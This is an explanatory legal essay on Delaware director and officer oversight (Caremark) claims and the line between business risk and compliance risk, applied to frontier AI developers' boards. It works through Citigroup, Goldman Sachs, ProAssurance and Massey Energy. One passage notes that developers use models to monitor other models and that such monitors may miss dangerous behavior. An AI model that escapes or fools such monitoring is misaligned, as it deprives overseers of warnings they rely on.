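# Business risk and legal compliance risk in director oversight claims over frontier AI safety

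## How Delaware law judges directors who failed to watch a risk

An oversight claim alleges that a corporation's directors or officers breached their duty of loyalty by failing, in bad faith, to monitor the company. Lawyers often call it a *Caremark* claim, after the 1996 Delaware case that gave it its modern form. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and its judges have written much of the law on directors' duties to their companies. They rarely let oversight claims succeed. The claims that survive a motion to dismiss tend to allege that the company broke the law while its board paid no attention.

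A case against the directors of a company that builds frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, might begin with the board letting management train or release a model that can do serious damage. The model then causes deaths or major property losses, the company pays fines and settlements, and its shares fall. A stockholder sues the directors and asks a court to make them personally repay the company. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a March 2026 post about AI systems that improve themselves, argues that boards deploying such systems already face this exposure, but concedes that no court has yet held that the safety of these systems is a risk the board itself must monitor.

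Directors' liability for failing to watch a risk depends largely on whether the court treats it as a business risk or a compliance risk. Business risk is the chance that a lawful commercial choice turns out badly for the company, and compliance risk is the chance that the company breaks the law. Delaware judges leave business risk almost entirely to directors, as the Delaware Court of Chancery did with losses on subprime mortgages in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009). They give directors no similar freedom to decide that breaking the law is worth the money. Releasing a dangerous model could involve either kind of risk. If no statute governed the release, the directors made a business decision that turned out badly. If they knew that the company had skipped a step required by California's SB 53, a 2025 safety statute for frontier developers, the same release with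 the same casualties starts to look like bad faith.

### The suit and its obstacles

The stockholder brings a derivative suit, which is filed on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. Any money recovered goes to the company, so people injured by the model have to bring their own claims to be compensated.

Delaware's corporation statute puts the board in charge of the company's affairs, including the decision whether to sue. A stockholder who sues on the company's behalf without first asking the board to do so must therefore plead specific facts showing that asking would have been futile because the directors could not have judged the request impartially. In *Citigroup*, the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for corporate disputes, required facts showing a substantial likelihood that the directors would be liable, not merely that they would be deciding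 whether to sue themselves.

Directors owe the company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide. A director breaches it only by gross negligence, which in Delaware means something close to recklessness. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act for the company's benefit rather than their own or someone else's.

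Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless the plaintiff rebuts that presumption, the court reviews only how the directors reached their decision, not its merits. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), Chancellor William Allen wrote that even if a judge or jury later thinks a decision was "stupid" or "egregious", the directors are not liable if the process was rational or they were trying in good faith to advance the company's interests. He quoted Judge Learned Hand's question from an older opinion, "Must a director guarantee that his judgment is good?", and wrote that stockholders who wanted better judgment should have elected other people.

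In practice, directors' main protection is exculpation, which frees them from paying damages for breach of the duty of care. Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets a company's charter provide this protection, though not for disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of law.

Together, these rules end most suits early. If the charter has removed liability for carelessness, a merely careless director faces no real prospect of paying damages. The board can then judge a request to sue impartially, so if the stockholder sued without making one, the court dismisses the case before anyone has questioned a witness. Only an allegation of bad faith can survive dismissal, and the stockholder has to support it with specific facts at the start, often from minutes and policies obtained under a separate statutory right to inspect the company's records. Stockholders are unlikely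 to succeed against a board that skimmed a model's safety report and approved the release, because they have to show that the directors knew they were neglecting a duty.

### From *Graham* to *Caremark*

Delaware law did not always require directors to look for wrongdoing. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Manufacturing Company* (1963), employees of an industrial manufacturer had violated federal antitrust law. Stockholders argued that the directors should have known, though nobody claimed that they did. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the directors, holding that without some cause for suspicion they had no duty to "install and operate a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing.

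Read broadly, that holding protects a board that arranges never to hear bad news, because such a board never has cause for suspicion. Allen narrowed it in *Caremark*. Caremark International was a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. It paid doctors for consulting and research, and some of those doctors prescribed its products to patients on Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs. Federal law forbids paying for such referrals. The contracts were not illegal in themselves, but they could easily hide kickbacks. In 1994 a federal grand jury in Minnesota charged that the company had paid one doctor more than $1.1 million to induce him to distribute a growth hormone. The company eventually pleaded guilty to a single count of mail fraud and paid roughly $250 million to government agencies and private parties. Stockholders sued the directors to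 recover that money. The two sides then settled for a new compliance committee and some promises about future conduct, and asked Allen to approve the deal.

Allen distinguished losses caused by a board's bad decision, where the business judgment rule applies, from losses caused by a board's failure to act when attention might have prevented them. Most of what goes wrong in a large company belongs in the second group, because employees far below the board make most of the company's decisions. Allen wrote that *Graham* meant only that directors may assume their employees are honest until something suggests otherwise. It did not excuse directors from having some way of finding out. Directors cannot supervise a company without timely information. A sensible board also could not ignore the federal sentencing guidelines adopted in 1991, which raised fines on corporate offenders and rewarded companies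 that ran compliance programs.

Directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an information and reporting system that they judge adequate. How detailed the system should be is a business judgment. Directors are rarely liable if their attempt fails. In *Caremark*, the Delaware Court of Chancery required a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, for example by a board that never even tried to set up a reporting system. The court called this theory of liability "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on, and found essentially no evidence for it against Caremark's directors.

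Two details of the opinion bear on AI developers. Allen described a system that would inform the board about "both the corporation's compliance with law and its business performance", which does not limit the duty to legal risk. A little later, he referred more narrowly to liability for losses "caused by non-compliance with applicable legal standards". The 1996 opinion therefore left the distinction between business risk and compliance risk unclear, and later judges had to define it.

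Allen treated whether directors knowingly let the company break the law as a separate question from failure to monitor, and found no evidence that they had. Caremark's directors knew about the contracts with doctors, but experts had told them that the practices were lawful, though open to challenge, and nothing suggested that relying on this advice was unreasonable. The statute was vague and few courts had interpreted it. A frontier developer's board could be in much the same position for some years, with a new safety statute, no case law, and counsel advising that the company's reading is defensible. If the advice is honest and the board has no reason to doubt it, *Caremark* suggests that the board has not knowingly broken the law, even if the reading turns out to be wrong.

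Allen was approving a settlement that both sides supported, so no one had contested the new duty or needed it to win. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty ten years later.

### What counts as bad faith

The Delaware Supreme Court first had to explain what bad faith is. It did so when it decided *In re Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2006), a case about executive pay. Disney had hired Michael Ovitz as its president, dismissed him after about a year and paid him roughly $130 million in severance. Stockholders lost at trial and appealed, arguing among other things that the trial judge had defined bad faith wrongly. The justices rejected that argument and gave guidance on what the term means.

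Intending to harm the company is plainly bad faith. Gross negligence, on its own, is not. The court reasoned that if carelessness counted as bad faith, exculpation would protect nobody, and neither would the separate statute that lets companies cover their directors' legal costs and liabilities. Between these lies a conscious disregard of one's responsibilities, and the court held that this is bad faith too, even where the director gains nothing by it. It then endorsed three examples from the trial judge's opinion:

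- A director intentionally acts for some purpose other than the company's best interests.
- A director acts "with the intent to violate applicable positive law".
- A director intentionally fails to act in the face of a known duty to act.

The court called these the most salient examples and left room for others.

Positive law is binding law, such as a statute, a regulation or a court order. It does not include industry standards, voluntary promises or official guidance, so it excludes much of what has been written about AI safety. The risk management framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for instance, is voluntary, so a director who decides to ignore it does not thereby intend to break the law. Stanford Law School suggests that a court might still consult the framework when asking whether a company had any reasonable system of oversight.

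The second example also does not involve a failure to watch. A board would be acting in bad faith if it received excellent reports every week, understood them, and still chose to break a statute because the fine was smaller than the profit. The reports would mostly serve as evidence of what the board knew.

The Delaware Supreme Court placed oversight claims under the third example a few months later, in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches, had unwittingly held accounts for two men running a Ponzi scheme. Its employees had failed to file the reports of suspicious activity that federal law requires. The bank paid $40 million in fines and $10 million in civil penalties, and stockholders sued the directors. The stockholders conceded that the board had seen no red flags, meaning warnings that reached it and pointed to wrongdoing or serious danger inside the company.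 They argued instead that the board had never set up proper controls.

The justices approved Allen's standard and gave it the form that courts still use. A plaintiff can win in one of two ways:

- Under the first prong, the directors utterly failed to put any reporting system or controls in place.
- Under the second prong, they had such a system but consciously failed to monitor or oversee it, and so disabled themselves from learning of problems that needed their attention.

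In practice, the second prong mostly concerns red flags that a board saw and ignored. Under either prong, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The court also held that a director who knowingly neglects oversight breaches the duty of loyalty, even without a conflict of interest, and exculpation does not cover breaches of that duty.

AmSouth's directors won easily. A review by the accounting firm KPMG showed that the bank had employed an anti-money-laundering compliance officer since 1998, who presented to the board every year. A department of nineteen people worked on the subject, and a board committee reviewed it every quarter. These measures failed to catch the scheme, but the Delaware Supreme Court said the plaintiffs were trying "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith".

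The stockholders' case failed even though a federal regulator had formally determined that the bank's program "lacked adequate board and management oversight", which the bank neither admitted nor denied. Similarly, a regulator's finding that a frontier developer's safety governance was poor would not, by itself, make its directors liable to the company. It would show that the system was weak, but stockholders would still need evidence of what the directors knew. A finding that reached the board before the harm would help stockholders far more than one that came after it.

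Like *Caremark*, the second prong does not settle whether directors must monitor business risk as well as legal compliance. It refers to directors who fail to learn of "risks or problems requiring their attention", which could describe a collapsing market or an unsafe model as easily as a crime. Stockholders can rely on that wording, but directors can point out that *Graham*, *Caremark* and *Stone* all concerned violations of federal law by employees.

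Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI makes it harder to prove what directors knew more than it changes the rule. Matera mostly discusses companies that use AI to monitor themselves, where software decides which warnings people see. A board cannot consciously ignore a warning that never appeared. But if the board learns that the software is missing problems, for example because whistleblower complaints do not match its reports, Matera counts that as a separate red flag. The point fits frontier developers well because they use models to monitor other models. A director who has heard that these monitors miss dangerous behavior can no longer take much reassurance from a lack of alerts.

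### Officers

Oversight cases had for years concerned directors, but the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to corporate officers in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). Stockholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the global head of human resources at McDonald's, had let a culture of sexual harassment develop and had harassed employees himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their own fields, and must deal with red flags there or report them upward. As with directors, officers are liable only if they acted in bad faith. An officer can generally leave problems in other departments to the people who run them, but legal violations are treated more strictly, so an officer who receives credible information that the company is breaking the law cannot dismiss it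 as another department's responsibility.

At an AI developer, this would apply to the executives who see the test results first. The head of safety or the chief technology officer may know about a failed evaluation weeks before any director does, and may know whether anyone reported it.

The opinion is less secure than its fame suggests, because the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* later ended the claim against Fairhurst on the ground that stockholders had never asked the board to sue him. The claims against the directors also failed, and the whole suit was over by March 1, 2023, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reported. An officer can therefore owe the duty and still be hard to sue for breaching it, because an impartial board keeps control of the claim. The court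 has still kept to the principle. Morris James' *Segway Inc. v. Hong Cai* (2024) summarizes a December 2023 ruling on a claim by the scooter company Segway against its former president. The court confirmed there that officers are liable only for bad faith. The complaint was about falling sales, a clear example of business risk.

### Which developers these cases reach

Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes about what directors owe their company, wherever the company does its work. AmSouth was based in Alabama and Caremark in Illinois, but Delaware law governed their directors because both were Delaware corporations. The law that the company breaks can come from any jurisdiction. It was federal in *Graham*, *Caremark* and *Stone*, and a California safety statute is positive law for a Delaware judge too.

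OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware. OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic PBC are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the stockholders' financial interests. These directors also owe the ordinary duties of care and loyalty. Alphabet, the parent of Google, is an ordinary Delaware corporation. Meta was one too at the end of 2025, although the press had reported earlier that year that it was considering moving its incorporation to Texas.

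Delaware law does not directly govern some other developers. Microsoft is a Washington corporation. Elon Musk founded xAI as a Nevada corporation, and SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Judges in those states often consult Delaware opinions, but their own statutes come first. Nevada's statute makes directors liable for damages only if their breach of duty involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Texas enacted a similar rule in 2025 for companies with listed shares and for others that opt in. It also lets many of these companies bar derivative suits by stockholders who hold less than a chosen stake of up to 3 percent, a threshold that would exclude nearly every stockholder at a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

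Under the Texas and Nevada statutes, a board that never set up a reporting system might escape liability unless the judge treated its neglect as intentional misconduct. Both statutes make an exception for knowing violations of law, so a stockholder of a Texas or Nevada developer who can prove one still has a claim. These stockholders therefore have even more reason than Delaware stockholders to look for a statute that the company broke.

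## Citigroup: losses from business risk are not a failure of oversight

Stockholders sued Citigroup's directors to make them repay billions of dollars that the bank had lost on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. The stockholders could not point to any violation of a statute. They argued instead that the directors had ignored plain signs of a coming collapse. In February 2009 Chancellor William Chandler of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed that claim, and Delaware judges were still quoting his reasons in 2023.

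Citigroup had pooled mortgage securities into collateralized debt obligations and sold investors slices of these pools with different levels of risk. It gave some buyers the right to sell their investment back at its original value, so the bank kept a risk it appeared to have sold. By late 2007 it had about $55 billion of direct subprime exposure, including $43 billion in the slices with first claim on the borrowers' payments. On November 4 the bank estimated it would write off a further $8 billion to $11 billion, and the first Delaware plaintiff sued five days later. In January 2008 Citigroup announced an $18.1 billion write-down, a quarterly loss of $9.83 billion, and a 40 percent cut in its dividend.

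The 86-page complaint listed many red flags, nearly all of them public. In May 2005 the economist Paul Krugman wrote in the *New York Times* that he saw signs of a housing bubble. A year later the lender Ameriquest closed all 229 of its retail offices. Another lender, ResMae, filed for bankruptcy in February 2007, rating agencies downgraded subprime bonds in July, and two Bear Stearns hedge funds failed in August. The stockholders thought these directors should have been especially alert because most of them sat on the board's risk committee and counted as financial experts. Most had also been on the board during Citigroup's dealings with Enron, which had cost the bank about $120 million in penalties and repaid profits.

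But the stockholders had to concede that Citigroup had a system for monitoring risk. The board's Audit and Risk Management Committee met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007, and its duties included discussing the bank's major credit, market and liquidity risks with management. So the stockholders could hardly say that the board had utterly failed to set up a system. They needed facts showing that the directors knew the system was inadequate or consciously ignored the information it produced.

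### Why Chandler dismissed the claim

In a typical oversight case, employees break the law and the board fails to notice. Citigroup's stockholders complained instead that the directors had not recognized how risky subprime securities were. Chandler saw this as a complaint about a bad business decision, presented as an oversight claim. Delaware law already covered bad decisions through the duty of care and the business judgment rule, and Citigroup's charter freed directors from paying damages for carelessness. Gentile and Christensen (2009), in *In re Citigroup*, warned that these protections would have become secondary if stockholders could avoid them by relabeling the claim. Their law firm had represented the Citigroup defendants, but their point is sound because almost any bad investment can be described as a failure to monitor a risk.

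Chandler also distrusted his own ability to judge the decision. People who know how something turned out tend to exaggerate how predictable it was (hindsight bias). A huge loss may mean that the directors misjudged the risk, or that they judged it correctly and an unlikely event happened anyway. Chandler thought a court could almost never tell which. After a decision fails, people can always find some sign that it was wrong, and with losses as staggering as Citigroup's, he wrote, it was tempting to think that one would have chosen better.

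Chandler defined risk as the chance that an investment's return will differ from what the investor expected. Companies that accept more risk can earn more, and he regarded choosing how much to accept as the essence of business judgment. That choice is most of a bank's business. If directors were liable for failing to monitor "excessive" risk, a judge would have to decide how much risk was excessive, and even a judge with perfect foresight would be doing the directors' job.

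The red flags were insufficient because they showed only that the housing market was getting worse, not that anyone at Citigroup was doing anything wrong or that the directors knew of a flaw in the bank's controls and did nothing about it. Chandler also rejected the Enron argument, because helping Enron hide its finances had nothing to do with investing in mortgages. He contrasted Citigroup with *McCall v. Scott*, a federal case in which the company had already gone through an investigation and settlement over the same kind of billing practices at issue in the suit.

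Chandler did not hold Citigroup's directors to a higher standard because of their financial expertise, but he accepted that what a director knows and understands is relevant to bad faith. Machine learning researchers on a frontier developer's board would likewise owe the company the same duties as the other directors, but would find it harder to claim that they had not understood a test result.

As an example of a proper oversight claim, Chandler cited a case against managers of the insurer AIG that the same court had allowed to proceed two weeks earlier. The complaint alleged pervasive fraud reaching the company's highest levels, and the court had said that it supported calling the top officials leaders of a "criminal organization". The executives running the divisions involved were unlikely to have missed frauds that large. Chandler wrote that directors must have systems to alert them to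 fraud and crime, but that a similar duty to monitor business risk would be "fundamentally different".

Chandler acknowledged that the contrast was partly procedural, because the AIG plaintiffs had to meet a more lenient pleading standard. Suits that allege lawbreaking can also fail. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Oklahoma Firefighters Pension & Retirement System v. Corbat* (2018) reported that in 2017 the court dismissed a suit over legal violations by Citigroup employees.

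In footnote 78, Chandler argued that the stockholders' theory leads to an absurd conclusion. Directors who foresaw the subprime crash could have not only avoided losses but also made a fortune by betting against subprime securities. If directors owe damages for failing to predict a crash, they should also owe damages for failing to profit from it, even at a bank that lost nothing.

Chandler concluded that losses from business risks, "even catastrophic losses", do not by themselves show misconduct. He would not consider whether $55 billion of subprime exposure was worth the risk. The only claim to survive concerned Charles Prince, the departing chief executive, who according to the stockholders was to receive $68 million, an office, an assistant and a car with a driver. Chandler let the stockholders argue that this was waste, a deal so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would accept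 it, and he was willing to consider whether Prince's promises in return were worth the money.

### What remained possible after *Citigroup*

Chandler wrote that a stockholder might be able to make a claim over business risk "under some set of facts", but he did not say which facts. Elsewhere he wrote that a director acts in bad faith by consciously disregarding an obligation to be reasonably informed about the business "and its risks". A board that deliberately refused to learn about the company's main danger would seem to act in bad faith by that standard.

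Gentile and Christensen thought the ruling recognized a duty to oversee business performance and effectively ended it at the same time. They thought a board might still violate this duty by never considering a risk so obvious that only bad faith could explain the omission, though they expected such boards to be very rare. They also noted that Citigroup's committee was responsible for the kind of risk that caused the losses. If it had monitored other risks but never considered this one, the outcome would have been less certain. An AI developer's board could face that uncertainty if it reviewed outages, copyright suits and data leaks every quarter but had never discussed whether the company's models could help someone make a biological weapon. A judge could reasonably find either that the board monitored risk or that it had no system for monitoring the risk that mattered.

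The Delaware courts returned to the question in *In re Goldman Sachs Group, Inc. Shareholder Litigation* (2011). The stockholders alleged that Goldman paid its employees between 44 and 48 percent of its net revenue year after year, which encouraged them to gamble with the firm's capital, and that the directors failed to control the gambling. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock considered legal compliance and business risk separately. He held that lawful but risky trades, such as betting against the mortgage market, are not red flags for compliance because they do not suggest that anyone is breaking the law. He noted that the court had never definitively said whether directors have a duty to monitor business risk, but he did not need to decide because Goldman's board had a committee to monitor it and, by the stockholders' own allegations, knew about the mortgage positions. Even if the duty existed,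 he added, it could not allow a court to decide how much risk was appropriate.

In a footnote, Glasscock wrote that if the duty existed, a stockholder would have to prove that the board consciously failed to set up any system for monitoring risk, or consciously disregarded red flags that employees were taking risks that were improper on their face. Risks that merely looked ill-advised or "even bone-headed" afterwards would not be enough. This test is more specific than anything Chandler wrote, but Glasscock did not explain what could make a lawful risk improper on its face if judges may not ask whether it was too large.

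The footnote concerns risks that employees take, as does the theory that *Board's Duty to Monitor Risk* (Miller, 2010) identifies behind the *Citigroup* suit. Under that theory, directors might be liable if traders or other junior employees take excessive risks and the board fails to discover and stop them. A good test came in 2012, when JPMorgan Chase's London trading desk lost more than $6 billion. The bank paid American and British regulators $920 million over "unsafe and unsound practices", and a pension fund sued 22 of its directors and executives, according to Courthouse News.

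Glasscock dismissed the suit, *Asbestos Workers Local 42 Pension Fund v. Bammann*, in May 2015. Garza (2015) explained in *JPMorgan Fights Off Another Suit Over Its Failure to Control the London Whale* that other courts had already decided that JPMorgan's stockholders had to ask the board before suing, and the fund could not reopen the question. The court therefore ruled on procedure, although the fund had brought some of the strongest facts yet on business risk.

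Vice Chancellor Lori Will came closer to ruling such claims out in *In re ProAssurance Corp. Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). ProAssurance had mostly insured doctors in small practices against malpractice suits until it took on TeamHealth, a national company with more than 18,000 clinicians. TeamHealth's claims grew, and ProAssurance's outside actuary wanted larger reserves than management would record, at one point $65 million rather than $61 million. In February 2020 the company announced that its reserves for earlier years were $51.5 million short, which it blamed on the TeamHealth account. The stockholders argued that the board had acted in bad faith by letting management disregard the company's own expert. When Will asked whether anything illegal had happened, their lawyer said they were not claiming so.

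Will dismissed the case, writing that business risks are "shades of gray" while legal compliance risks are "black and white". That overstates how clear the law is. In *Caremark* itself, the company's advisers had called its contracts with doctors lawful but open to challenge. But Will's conclusion did not depend on the contrast, because experienced underwriters may reject an actuary's advice without acting in bad faith, and the board had followed the account so closely that she called its involvement painful.

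Will's opinion leaves less room for a business risk claim than Glasscock's footnote did. She described the second prong as conscious disregard of a violation of positive law, which literally excludes business risk. But she also wrote that directors must try in good faith to monitor "key corporate risks", and she accepted that one could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which failing to monitor business risk led to liability. She took that phrase from a 2022 ruling about a hack at the software company SolarWinds. A business risk claim still seems possible only against a board that made no attempt to monitor a central danger, since directors who monitored the danger but chose badly would probably not be liable.

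Two months later, in *Segway Inc. v. Cai*, Will applied the same reasoning to an officer, Segway's former president Judy Cai. According to the law firm Potter Anderson, falling sales and rising unpaid customer bills were not red flags, because Segway had not alleged accounting fraud or any other serious legal violation within Cai's area of responsibility. The D&O Diary's *Delaware Court High Barrier for Oversight Claims Against Officers* (2023) quotes Will as saying that the oversight doctrine is not meant for "everyday business problems". According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the decision settles the question of oversight claims against officers over routine business risks.

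A stockholder of an AI developer could reply that mass casualties are not an everyday problem. But when Will described the extraordinary cases for which the doctrine exists, she mentioned only boards and officers who fail to set up a compliance system or who disregard the law. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* reports that oversight liability "generally" covers legal compliance risks and not business risks, which allows for an exception but does not identify one.

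### The new test for suing without asking the board

*Citigroup* was formally a decision about whether stockholders could sue without first asking the board, and the test for that has changed. In 2009 the court used one test for suits over a board's decisions and another for suits over its failure to act. The Delaware Supreme Court refined the test in September 2021 in a case involving Mark Zuckerberg, as Simpson Thacher's *Recent Delaware Derivative Stockholder Litigation Developments* (2021) reported. Judges now consider each director individually and ask whether the director:

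- received a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct,
- faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or
- lacks independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability.

If the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half of the directors, the stockholder can sue without asking.

This does not affect what Chandler said about business risk. A director protected by exculpation still faces a substantial likelihood of liability only if the complaint describes bad faith, and a bad business decision is not bad faith. Will applied the new test in *ProAssurance* and found that at least seven of the 13 directors could have impartially considered a request to sue. *Segway* is stronger evidence because the company itself brought that suit, so the claim failed even though no one had to justify not asking the board first.

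The director-by-director approach may make cases like *Citigroup* harder to bring. The stockholders in that case mostly accused the directors as a group, and Chandler said in a footnote that the outcome might have been different if they had made specific allegations about each director.

### The defense for a frontier developer's directors

Suppose a developer releases a model, a user kills many people with its help, and stockholders sue the directors. If no binding law governed the release, the directors could take most of their defense from these cases. They would describe the release as a trade-off between risk and return, since more testing would have reduced revenue and allowed competitors to catch up. They would produce the minutes of a safety committee that met every month. Open letters and forecasts about the dangers of AI would not help the stockholders, just as Krugman's column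 did not help the plaintiffs in Citigroup, because they concern the whole industry and do not show wrongdoing at this company.

If the safety team or an outside evaluator had urged delay, the directors would cite *ProAssurance*, where management was free to take a less cautious view than its expert. They would also warn the judge about hindsight, because a developer runs thousands of tests on a model before releasing it, and after a disaster someone will find one that looks like a warning. They might add, borrowing from footnote 78, that other stockholders could have sued them for losing the market if they had held back a safe model.

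This defense is weakest against the developer's own test results. Citigroup's red flags came from newspapers and other companies' announcements, whereas a report that the developer's new model gives working instructions for making a nerve agent directly concerns the developer and the decision at hand. Gentile and Christensen suggest defining a red flag as information that presents the board with an immediately known duty to act, and such a report might qualify.

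The directors would answer that under *Goldman Sachs* and *ProAssurance* a red flag has to point to illegality, and that selling a dangerous product is not always illegal. They would probably win if they had discussed the report and had some reason for going ahead. They would be in much more trouble if they had received the report and never discussed it, because the business judgment rule does not protect a board that made no decision.

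### Losses that fall on outsiders

Citigroup's stockholders had bought shares in a bank that made money by taking financial risks. They benefited while subprime lending was profitable and lost when it collapsed. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would mostly hurt people who own no shares in the developer and never agreed to the risk. The catastrophic losses Chandler wrote about were losses to the company, so he did not have to consider whether his reasoning extended to deaths.

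Much of Citigroup's reasoning also applies to AI safety. Hindsight distorts a judge's view of an accident as easily as it distorts a view of an investment, and perhaps more when people have died. Judges are no better at estimating the chance that a model will help start an epidemic than at pricing mortgage securities. An open letter about AI risk is not evidence of misconduct inside a particular company, whether the victims are investors or the public.

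Chandler's argument about risk and return is harder to extend to losses that fall on bystanders. Investors accept greater risk because they expect a greater return, and he ended his opinion by defending directors' discretion as a way to maximize shareholder value in the long term. That is a good reason for stockholders to bear the losses when a risky decision fails, but not for bystanders, who would have received none of the profits.

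Limited liability widens the gap, because stockholders cannot lose more than they invested. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is considering a release that would add $3 billion to its value but has a one in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, more than three times the gain. But the stockholders can lose at most the $500 billion the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $500 million. A board that cared only about stockholders' money would approve the release, even though, leaving aside any benefit to users, the expected harm to the public far exceeds the gain.

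Footnote 78 is also less persuasive here. A bank that foresees a crash can profit by betting on it, but a developer has no similar way to profit from foreseeing a massacre. A court could hold directors liable for ignoring that danger without also making them liable for missed profits.

Later rulings still give stockholders little reason to think harm to outsiders would change the result. In *Goldman Sachs*, Glasscock treated three mortgage deals as lawful business decisions, although the firm had bet against its clients and they lost money. On a fourth deal, clients lost $1 billion and Goldman settled a federal fraud case, but he held that one such transaction did not suggest bad faith by the board. But Goldman's clients were investors who knew that someone was taking the other side of the trade, so they are a poor comparison for bystanders.

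A case about General Motors is closer to frontier AI safety than Citigroup is. The company's reporting system failed for five years to alert its directors to deadly flaws in its ignition switches, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the stockholders' suit in February 2016, as Delaware Litigation reported. According to Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explores Risk Management Duties*, the lower court had held that a generally weak risk management process is not enough for liability. The board must have consciously failed in its duty, which requires some warning of a real and specific problem. Federal law requires carmakers to report safety defects, so this was not purely a business risk case, but the stockholders still lost because they could not show what the directors knew.

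A derivative suit also accounts poorly for harm to outsiders because it compensates the company. Deaths affect the damages only to the extent that they cost the company money. Public benefit corporations such as Anthropic PBC and OpenAI Group PBC are a partial exception, because their directors could not easily defend a release by saying they were entitled to consider only shareholder value. But under Delaware's statute, these directors owe outsiders no duty on account of the public benefit, and the law protects an informed, disinterested decision about how to balance outsiders' interests against stockholders' unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

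A judge who wanted to treat harm to outsiders differently would still need a standard for acceptable risk. Glasscock would not let courts decide how much financial risk Goldman could take, and courts have no better basis for deciding how much risk to outsiders' lives is acceptable. A legislature can set that limit. A judge can then ask whether the directors knew that the company was violating the statute, without having to decide how dangerous a model may be.

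## Massey Energy: directors may not choose to break the law for profit

Federal and state laws limit how much risk a coal company may take with its miners' lives. Massey Energy, a Delaware corporation and the largest coal producer in Central Appalachia, broke those laws for years. On April 5, 2010, its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia exploded and killed 29 miners, in the deadliest American mining accident in 40 years. Stockholders sued the directors and officers. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine (2011) explained in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* why directors may not treat breaking the law as a business strategy, and Delaware judges still quote him.

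### Massey's record

Don Blankenship ran Massey from 2000 to 2010. In a 2005 memo he told the heads of the company's underground mines to ignore anyone who asked them to do anything but "run coal". His examples of work to refuse included building overcasts, which help ventilate a mine. A few days later he wrote again that he had not meant to put profit ahead of safety, but Strine thought employees could reasonably believe that he had meant to.

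In 2006 a fire at Massey's Aracoma mine killed two miners. The company pleaded guilty in 2008 to criminal charges that included willfully violating safety standards and making a false statement. That year it also agreed to pay $20 million over an alleged 4,500 violations of its water permits. A jury had already awarded $2 million to a safety inspector who said Massey fired him for reporting violations to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). MSHA's citations against the company rose every year from 2005 to 2009, when they reached 10,653.

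In 2008 the board settled an earlier derivative suit by creating a safety and environmental committee that had to report on compliance every quarter. But the directors left Blankenship in charge, and he kept saying in public that he knew more about safety than the regulators did. On Labor Day 2009 he told a crowd that the idea of politicians caring more about miners' safety than Massey did was "as silly as global warming". Bobby Inman, the lead independent director, agreed with him that MSHA favored unions and was singling out Massey's non-union mines.

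An inquiry commissioned by West Virginia's governor concluded that Massey could have prevented the explosion. The mine's ventilation did not clear flammable methane, the company had not spread enough crushed limestone to stop coal dust from igniting, and the water sprayers meant to put out small fires failed. Inspectors had cited the mine over its ventilation every month in 2009. Nearly 79 percent of the 1,803 dust samples MSHA took after the explosion did not meet federal rules.

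### The motion the stockholders lost

Strine was deciding whether to block a merger, not whether Massey's directors were liable. After the explosion, Massey had agreed to sell itself to Alpha Natural Resources, a competitor with a better safety record. In the merger, Alpha would acquire Massey's legal claims, including any against Massey's directors. The stockholders asked Strine to block the deal, arguing that Massey's board should have preserved the value of those claims for them. He refused on May 31, 2011, the day before the stockholders were to vote on the merger.

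The stockholders' expert estimated that the disaster and its aftermath cost Massey between $900 million and $1.4 billion. Strine thought the claims against the directors were worth far less. The stockholders would have to prove what each director knew, and even the wealthy directors might be unable to pay a judgment large enough to matter to a company of Massey's size.

The directors had also argued that the claims would not survive a motion to dismiss, but Strine saw "little doubt" that they would. The board could point to its committee and safety programs, but the complaint supported an inference that the directors were making only a token effort while Massey, which already had a criminal record, continued to commit serious violations. The directors replied that Massey's violations per inspection day were close to the industry average, and that citations had risen because MSHA was enforcing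 the rules more strictly. Strine said those arguments would deserve careful consideration at trial.

The judge declined to predict how a trial would end. Independent directors had less reason than managers to put profit ahead of the law. Even the case against Blankenship had a weakness, because he had no reason to risk destroying a mine he wanted to profit from.

No Delaware court decided the question. Chancellor Andre Bouchard dismissed the claims in 2017 because the stockholders had lost the right to bring them when the sale closed, according to Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative and Class Action Litig* (2017). By then, a federal jury had convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanor for which he spent a year in prison. *Massey* is therefore good authority on what directors may not do, but it is little evidence of how often stockholders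 can hold them liable for doing it.
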